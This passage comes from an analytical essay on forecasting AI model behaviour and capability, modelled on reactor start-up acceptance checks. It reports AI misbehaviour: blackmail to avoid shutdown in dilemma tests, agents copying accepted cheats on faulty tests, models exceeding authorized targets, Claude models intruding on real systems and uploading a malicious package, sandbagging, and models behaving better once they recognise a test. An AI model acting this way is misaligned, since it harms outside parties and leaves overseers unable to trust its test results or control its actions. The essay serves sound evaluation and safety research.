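Across all 20 kinds, about half the simulation's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate, and 15 were within a factor of two. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 gave similar accuracy, with about half the predictions within a factor of 1.5 and 13 within a factor of two. The worst prediction from this assumption was off by only a factor of five. The simulation did not do better overall on the statistical measure that OpenAI had chosen beforehand.

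The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than the no-change assumption for eight. OpenAI also studied prohibited content across three releases, where 13 rates changed this much. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, while the company's usual tests, built from deliberately difficult prompts, got it right for seven. This is an advantage for an acceptance check, which is meant to detect changes.

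But all five predictions that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. If a developer had approved the model because the predicted rates were acceptable, those errors would have been in the unsafe direction.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, but this one did not. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, for example in how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the part of the simulation that it suspects most, and the next blind forecast can test whether this removes the large errors.

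The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table were blind, but they came too late to guide the release. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the simulation and registered the table's forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions. A tolerance for an AI model would have to be wide enough to cover these weekly swings, whereas a core's critical boron concentration changes slowly and engineers can calculate the change.

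A simulation is also likely to miss failures that are very rare relative to its sample size. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities might help, as might sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

Outside researchers cannot see private conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The sample was about 100,000 conversations, and OpenAI calculates that a misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. Public data can therefore give outsiders a rough independent check on common failures in chats.

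### From training to behaviour

A simulation needs a finished model. Developers would prefer to predict before training how a given set of examples will change behaviour, but these predictions have been much less accurate.

The best-known surprise is emergent misalignment, which researchers described in 2025. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A model is misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) define the effect as broad but uneven misalignment after fine-tuning on something narrow. The unevenness makes forecasting harder, because a developer can know that the effect exists without knowing which questions will bring it out. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, but found none that produced a model that learned the narrow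 task equally well and stayed better aligned.

Training meant to improve behaviour can also have unexpected effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma, such as one where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over three such tests. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

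In another set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these examples matched the effect of 85 million tokens of temptations, although the advice looked much less like the test.

The quality of the answers strongly affected the misbehaviour rate. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers left out this last step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. The two sets of examples covered the same kinds of dilemma in the same format, and a developer who knew only that much could not have predicted which set would work, which the researchers found out by training on both.

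Training a model on examples that closely resemble a test also makes the test less useful for prediction. Training on the temptations lowered scores on the dilemma tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Engineers took a similar risk when they adjusted nuclear data to fit measurements from the Superphénix reactor.

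In December 2026, Lindsey wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason may be that the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples. The models could end up with different values, which a forecast based only on the fine-tuning data would have missed.

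Removing bad examples from the training data does not reliably remove an unwanted trait. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied such traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a fictional dilemma. They traced both largely to the "teacher", an earlier model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The researchers do not yet know which features of the remaining examples pass the trait on.

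In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems searched for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test not used in the search, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So an improvement in a small model can be a fair guide to the direction of change in a somewhat larger one. However, the systems found these methods by trying them and measuring the results, and all ten failures already had good tests.

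### From one setting to another

A model may behave well in one setting and badly in another, even without further training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this training was enough for chat but not for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks after incidents that its safeguards had not prevented, then built new tests from those incidents.

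The largest measured change of this kind comes from teams of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

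In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. These are the results for the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
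| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

A developer who used tests of the agents working alone to predict their behaviour in a team would have been wrong by a factor of 13 once a cheat had been accepted.

The increase from 7% to 33% came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

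Models differed widely in how often they cheated. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9% without one, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where the record contained an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

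Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared.

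Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments that changed only a label, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so a forecast based on the first problem would have been wrong even for the same agents in the same networks.

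The results show that a rate measured for a single agent can be almost useless for predicting what the same model will do in a team. They cover one kind of task with one kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they do not measure how often agents cheat in real teams.

### Can theory or a model's internals predict behaviour?

Reactor engineers calculate how a core will behave from its materials and dimensions. The AI equivalent would start from the training data, or from the model's internal numbers, and calculate how often the model will lie or cheat. No theory can do this yet, but some can predict the direction of a change in behaviour.

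Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. If so, a model should behave worse when the AI in the dilemma has a name other than Claude, because its safety training is tied to that name, and it did behave worse. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs should also help, even if none of them mentions blackmail, and a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The theory correctly predicted the direction of both effects, but it could not have predicted the 19% figure.

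Vaid's theory had similar success. It drew on research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, and it correctly predicted that agents would copy accepted cheats more than rejected ones. It does not fully explain why most agents copied rejected cheats too. Vaid's second explanation is that agents could see in the record a method that worked when every honest program had failed.

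A more quantitative theory may come from the study of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, confirmed it in several training set-ups. They note that discussion of why traits spread still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Measuring these pressures could help developers find the cause of a bad trait during training. To forecast a trait before training, developers would also need to know what the model will try and which attempts will earn rewards.

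Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers try to work out what these represent.

Zhang and colleagues report the result closest to a real forecast. They found that the activations each test question produced in a model before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. A developer might use this to decide where to look for damage. But someone must first use models that have already gone through such training to learn how activations relate to scores, and that relation may not hold for a different kind of training.

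Researchers can also detect some internal states as they occur. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads activations, to recognise when the small open model Llama-3.1-8B had been told it was allowed to cheat. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference fits the idea that models treat acceptance as permission, but the support is weak because the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

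Researchers can strengthen one of a model's features, which are internal patterns that often correspond to a concept, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether strengthening it will have an effect. The team presents this work as preliminary, and it does not predict what the model will do without such an intervention.

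Interpretability can help predict which questions a model is likely to answer badly after a known kind of fine-tuning, and which internal changes will alter its behaviour. It cannot yet predict how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. A full calculation of behaviour from a model's internals does not look close. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress.

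Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now puts more effort into catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its causes afterwards. The team also says it needs interpretability partly to anticipate the effects of training. The work is urgent in part because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes could also make the forecasts of misbehaviour rates less reliable, because OpenAI's graders rely on written reasoning to recognise deception. If a model stops writing down its intentions, the predicted and observed rates could agree only because the graders miss the same cases before and after release.

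## Do AI evaluations measure the quantity that was predicted?

Surry's predicted boron concentration was for a core with every control rod fully withdrawn, and the engineers corrected the measured value to that condition. An AI model's score also depends on test conditions, often far more strongly, but developers have no general formula for converting a score from one set of conditions to another.

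### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games made by the ARC Prize foundation. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. The score compares the number of moves a player makes with the number people needed. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% in an adapted set-up and 70.3% in the standard one.

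The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. Before each move, a model works through the problem in private reasoning. In the standard set-up it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted set-up it also keeps its reasoning, and a summary replaces the older part of a long game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has a fuller comparison for an earlier version of the model, at different levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts):

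| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These twelve scores for one model on one test range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard set-up and by about 3 in the adapted one. A forecaster who had studied the effect of reasoning effort only in the standard set-up would have badly misjudged its effect in the adapted one. In the standard set-up, the model even scored higher with no reasoning effort than with a little.

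OpenAI had already looked into the cause with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in the same direction in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

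The effect varies by model, so forecasters cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a constant. The difference between each model's best scores was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It was 48 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Faisal.

Mixing the set-ups also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% looks like a gain of 92 points over GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%, but the gain on ARC Prize's standard set-up was 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates, in its headline, the effect of the harness, the software around a model. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory settings in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, albeit on the public games, so the newer model must account for much of the difference.

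### Tools, instructions and computing budget

Tools and instructions can affect results, as memory does. ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, and the model built route-finding programs for a maze game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Instructions can matter as much. In Vaid's experiments, adding one sentence to them made lone agents cheat far more often.

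In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored higher on an earlier ARC test when it was given more compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. A forecast of 76% would have been almost exactly right at the first budget and about 12 points too low at the second. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested, so neither score was measured on the released model.

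A prediction therefore has to specify the model version, instructions, tools, memory, reasoning effort and compute. It should also specify how unusual cases are scored. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, counts a task as incorrect if the model never produced an answer, which lowers the score even though the cause may have little to do with the model's reasoning ability.

Which set-up to hold fixed depends on the evaluation's purpose. ARC Prize defended the standard set-up as a fair way to compare companies' models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But the adapted score comes closer to measuring a model's capability. Relying on the standard score would be more dangerous for a safety check, because that score understates the model's capability.

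ARC Prize now reports both scores with clear labels and publishes its testing code, so other people can repeat a measurement and compare it with a prediction for the same conditions. Developers still cannot determine from these scores what users will achieve next year with tools that nobody has built yet.

### Broken tasks and leaked answers

Even under fixed conditions, a faulty test can give a wrong score. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. Developers widely used the benchmark to track progress until OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), recommended that they stop.

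The auditors took the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem did not specify. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentioned, so a correct repair with any other name failed. Other tests checked more than the description covered, such as three faults when it mentioned only one.

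Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If they really were unsolvable, no model could legitimately score more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would soon have predicted a score above the 84% limit.

Leaked answers raise scores, and leaks are likely because the problems come from public code that developers also use to train models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in at least some cases.

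The effects of faulty tests and leaked answers on a score can cancel out. If overly strict tests lower the score by six points and memorized answers raise it by six, the result may match the prediction. Repeating the evaluation would produce the same misleading match, much as repeating the boron measurement would when errors in the fuel and the boron-10 offset each other.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers counted 249. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 56 were. Broken tasks could be passed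 partly because some tests accepted incomplete repairs. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Audits like these are getting cheaper because AI models can do much of the checking, but they have limits. The agents and the engineers differed by 49 tasks, and both reviewed only the 286 that an automatic filter had flagged, so any faults the filter missed would remain. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels that benchmark "Flawed" and uses only the 484 problems its staff could validate on their own equipment. Epoch AI also upgraded its test set-up significantly in February 2026, so a change in scores around that date may have come from the upgrade.

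Reactor operators check the reactivity computer against a known change before they use it. Developers could check an automatic grader similarly by giving it several repairs that engineers know to be right or wrong, including correct ones that look different from the original.

ARC Prize tries to prevent both problems at the start. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people from the general public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, which rules out impossible tasks. The foundation reports top scores only on unpublished tasks. Keeping the tasks secret reduces the risk of leaks but makes errors in them harder for outsiders to find.

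### How precise is a score?

A sound test still gives an uncertain score, because its tasks are only a sample of those that developers could have chosen. If a model would succeed on a share p of all such tasks, and the test has n of them, the standard error of its score is

s = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a score of 70% on 200 tasks, s is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 times that on either side, from about 64% to 76%. Predicted scores of 66% and 74% would both be compatible with this result. The developer would need 800 tasks to halve the range.

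The formula assumes the tasks are independent, which they often are not. SWE-bench Verified takes all its problems from 12 projects, and a model whose training covered a project well tends to do better on all the problems from it. Suppose the 200 tasks come in ten groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the range widens to about 59–81%.

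A prediction can also be about the score on exactly these 200 tasks. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, and only the randomness in the model's answers remains. If a model always solves 120 of the tasks, never solves 40 and solves each of the other 40 half the time, its average score is again 70%, but the 95% range for a single run is only about 67–73%. Averaging four runs halves the width of that range. This comparison is easier to make precise, but it tests less, because a forecast can be right about these 200 tasks and wrong about the work they are supposed to represent.

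Measuring rare misbehaviour takes far larger samples, because a short test may contain no cases at all.

### Do the scores mean what their names suggest?

An AI developer might predict a model's coding score correctly and still be wrong about how useful the model is to programmers. Brand and Denain reviewed SWE-bench Verified for the research organisation Epoch AI and called it one of the best public tests of coding agents, but noted that it focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined a sample in which the original human fixes changed only about 17 lines of code on average.

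METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review AI-written repairs that the automatic grader had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of these repairs. The grader checks whether the code passes certain tests, while a maintainer also has to work with the code afterwards. The group was small and drawn from three projects, and other maintainers might be more lenient. But they were judging code for projects they run, so their decisions are closer to what an employer wants to know than a pass rate is.

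An evaluation's name is an even less reliable guide to what it measures when it tests behaviour. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported an alignment score of 37.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra on its GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this result in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* but doubts that such metrics measure alignment well. Mowshowitz thinks the model often goes beyond what users ask for and seems "pretty misaligned".

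Both observations could be correct, because asking permission in an insurance task and keeping to the limits of a coding request are different behaviours, and a model can do one well and the other badly. Mowshowitz relies partly on users' impressions, which give no rate, so that evidence is a reason to doubt the label rather than the 37.6%. A prediction about "alignment" is too vague to check, but a developer could check a prediction of how often the model discloses personal data in a defined set of insurance tasks.

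One remedy is to have people judge the work. For the GDPval benchmark, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers as a whole. OpenAI recommends this approach but calls it resource-intensive. Such tests therefore tend to be small, which increases the sampling error.

### A model can react to the test

Control rods absorb neutrons in the same way whether operators insert them for a measurement or to stop the reactor, but an AI model may recognise a test from its wording or surroundings and act differently as a result. In the problem with the unrequested parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "hidden tests will check new behavior". The hidden tests did check this, and the model planned its code with them in mind.

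There the effect was to raise a capability score. In a test of behaviour, the greater worry is that a model behaves better than it otherwise would. If it recognises a share r of the trials as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured rate = (1 − r)b + r·bₜ

where b is the rate when it does not recognise a test and bₜ the rate when it does. With b at 5%, bₜ at zero and r at 60%, the developer measures 2%. More trials would only make the 2% more precise. Correcting it would require knowing r, and a model that never writes down its suspicion gives the developer little to count.

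Comparing the result with a prediction may not help either. If the prediction comes from testing earlier models that recognised the tests just as often, it will also be 2% and match the result. To find the error, the developer needs rates from real use.

The same uncertainty affects an encouraging result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to exceed its authority. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A change that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new model may be more restrained in general, or only in situations that resemble this test. Kutasov and colleagues found the second pattern when they trained Claude on examples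 close to a test.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulation. They can then compare the results with the model's behaviour after release. The method works better for chats than for agents, because simulated tools still respond differently from real ones. Reading the model's reasoning can catch some cases where it recognises a test, but only if the reasoning mentions it.

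### Is testing still the low-hazard stage?

Operators test a core at almost no power partly for safety. A capability evaluation has no equivalent of low power. The developer sets the model up to do its best, so everything it can do is available during the test. Instead, the barrier between the test environment and the outside world keeps the hazard low.

That barrier failed in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their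 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

These models mistook a real environment for a test, the opposite of the mistake that most worries evaluators, and intruded on outside systems. They had been told that nothing was real, which made the exercise seem harmless and removed a reason for restraint. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how Claude acts under that instruction than of how it would act on an ordinary job.

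Testing a model before release is still safer than releasing it untested, because fewer people can use it and staff can stop the run. But testing is the low-hazard stage only if the isolation works, and a test of hacking ability should not be the first check of that. The NRC's principle is that safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment. For AI, this would mean checking the isolation separately before relying on it to contain a capable model.

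In October 2026, Anthropic took the simpler step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Disconnection protects outsiders as long as it is complete, but it also makes the test less like real use and possibly easier for the model to recognise. Developers can give the model copies of web pages instead, but a copy responds only in ways its makers anticipated, and the actions developers most need to learn about may be ones that nobody expected.

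## What would an acceptance check for AI models need?

An acceptance check modelled on reactor start-up tests would need:

1. a defined quantity, with fixed conditions for measuring it
2. a blind prediction, made by a method with a known record of errors
3. a tolerance that follows from a safety argument
4. a reason why agreement on the measured quantities supports claims about unmeasured ones
5. a stated range of similar models, within which the error record applies
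6. a rule for mismatches, and someone able to withhold approval

AI developers can define the quantity for many tests, and a few have made blind predictions. The other four requirements are mostly unmet, and linking measured to unmeasured behaviour is the furthest from being met.

### A quantity to predict and a record of predictions

Fixing the quantity mostly takes discipline, because developers have to write down the test conditions beforehand and keep to them. Anthropic (2026) describes such a lapse under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. When it reviewed the policy's first year, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but nobody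 could have used those scores to confirm a prediction of the models' full capability.

Some capabilities are hard to define. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Forecasters can't predict a judgement like that to within a few points unless the judges first agree on a scale.

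Blind predictions exist for GPT-4's loss, GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates and part of a Marin training run. Each concerned one model, but a track record needs predictions for many models. Developers would also have to register every prediction before they knew the result, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, and publish even those that turned out to be wrong.

### The tolerance and the danger mark

Take an invented test on which a score of 80 marks danger, because the developer's safeguards could not contain a model that capable. The developer predicts that a new model will score 60. Errors in past predictions have a spread of 15 points, so a tolerance of two spreads runs from 30 to 90. A model that scores 85 agrees with its prediction and passes, although it is dangerous. The tolerance excludes the danger mark only if

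60 + 2s < 80

which means that the spread, s, must be under 10 points.

Narrowing the tolerance alone would not help. If the spread stayed at 15 and the developer allowed only 20 points either way, ordinary forecast error would cause about 18% of models to fail. The predictions have to improve, or the model has to be further from the danger mark.

The usable margin is also smaller than 20 points. If the measured score has a standard error of 3 points from sampling, a model that scores 75 could have a true score of 80. Users may also find better tools than the testers had. Deducting 6 points for sampling error and 5 for better tools lowers the limit from 80 to 69, much as engineers deduct an allowance from rod worth before calculating the shutdown margin. The spread would then have to be under 4.5 points. The model-ladder forecasts in the earlier section imply a spread of about 5, even though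 they were not blind.

Even this assumes that the developer knows the spread, which takes many past forecasts. The table applies the 95/95 limits from the STAR programme to a prediction of 60, assuming errors that follow a bell curve with a measured spread of 5 points and no bias:

| Past blind forecasts | Tolerance (points) | Range around 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±25 | 35–85 |
| 10 | ±17 | 43–77 |
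| 30 | ±13 | 47–73 |
| 100 | ±11 | 49–71 |

Five forecasts are too few to exclude a danger mark of 80. Even a hundred would not exclude the stricter limit of 69, so more data alone would not be enough for this model.

It is also unclear how the 80 would be chosen. The 10% tolerance on rod worth follows from a calculation of how much reactivity the rods must offset. No comparable formula connects a score on a biology test with the chance that someone builds a weapon, so experts would have to set the mark by judgement. They would also need to know how well the safeguards must work. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the safeguards sections of OpenAI's framework generally state no level of assurance. Without one, nobody can work out how large a forecast error the safeguards could compensate for.

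A developer could use both limits together, as power plants do, with 69 as an acceptance criterion and the range around the prediction as a review criterion. If a weaker model were predicted to score 40 but scored 58, it would pass a threshold test because its score is well below 69. But the forecast would have been 18 points too low, and the developer would have good reason to distrust the same method's forecast for the next, larger model.

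An acceptance check would also need to investigate a score far below the prediction. If the model predicted to score 60 gets 35, the test software might have discarded the model's memory, some of the tasks might be broken, or the model might be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. In all three cases the model is more capable than its score suggests, yet a threshold test would count the low score as reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A forecast based on smaller models gives a second estimate that does not depend on whether the large model holds back, though it would fail if the small models had held back as well.

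### From measured to unmeasured behaviour

The same code calculates both the boron concentration that reactor operators measure and the course of a rod-ejection accident, which nobody triggers as a test. A correct boron prediction is therefore some evidence that the accident calculation is right. A scaling law for coding scores does not model deception, so a developer could predict fifty test scores perfectly and learn nothing about whether the model would sabotage its successor.

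In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that testing a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it is aligned, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Hubinger proposed also evaluating the developers, by asking them to demonstrate that they understand their model. One option was to have them predict how the model would generalise, meaning how it would behave in situations unlike its training. Another was an auditing game, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and a second team tries to find it.

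Hubinger liked predictions because the most important safety questions are about generalisation, such as whether a model will act against its operators once it has the chance. But it is still unclear why success on ordinary predictions should carry over to that question, and nobody can safely run the test that would settle it. Scaling laws, unlike the reactor's code, have the same problem.

Models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on most others, so correct forecasts for twenty varied tests give some support to a forecast for the twenty-first. The evidence on behaviour mostly suggests that results in one setting are a poor guide to results in another, as Vaid's experiments with lone agents and teams showed.

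Random selection could extend the check a little. A developer could seal predictions for 20 quantities, and an evaluator could choose 5 at random and measure only those. If 4 of the 20 predictions were badly wrong, the evaluator would have a 72% chance of finding at least one. The developer couldn't concentrate on those five, because nobody would know in advance which they were. Agreement on the five would then support the other fifteen predictions, but not claims about anything left off the list, including any behaviour too dangerous to measure.

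### Which models are similar enough?

An error record applies only to models like the ones that produced it. The closest AI equivalent of STAR's similarity conditions is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), lets a developer do less assessment for a "similarly safe or safer model", one that closely resembles a model that has already been through the full process. The risk scenarios must not differ materially, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible error, and the developer must know of no other difference that might raise the risk. METR's template for company safety frameworks (2025) has a separate section on such models.

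These conditions are a useful start, but they are meant to decide how much testing a new model needs, and they compare it with an old one in one direction only. A check based on predictions would also have to specify how the models were trained, because two models with similar scores may need different forecasting methods. For example, it might cover only models that start from the same pretrained model, use the same kinds of reward and receive no more than twice as much reinforcement learning.

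Anthropic already relies on similarity when it argues that its models are safe. Its August 2026 risk report claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists the argument's main weakness, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's loss figures show how quickly a record can go out of date. If the faster fall that Cotra and Denain found after February 2026 is real, a spread calculated from earlier extrapolations by date would have been far too small for the models that followed.

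### Who can withhold approval?

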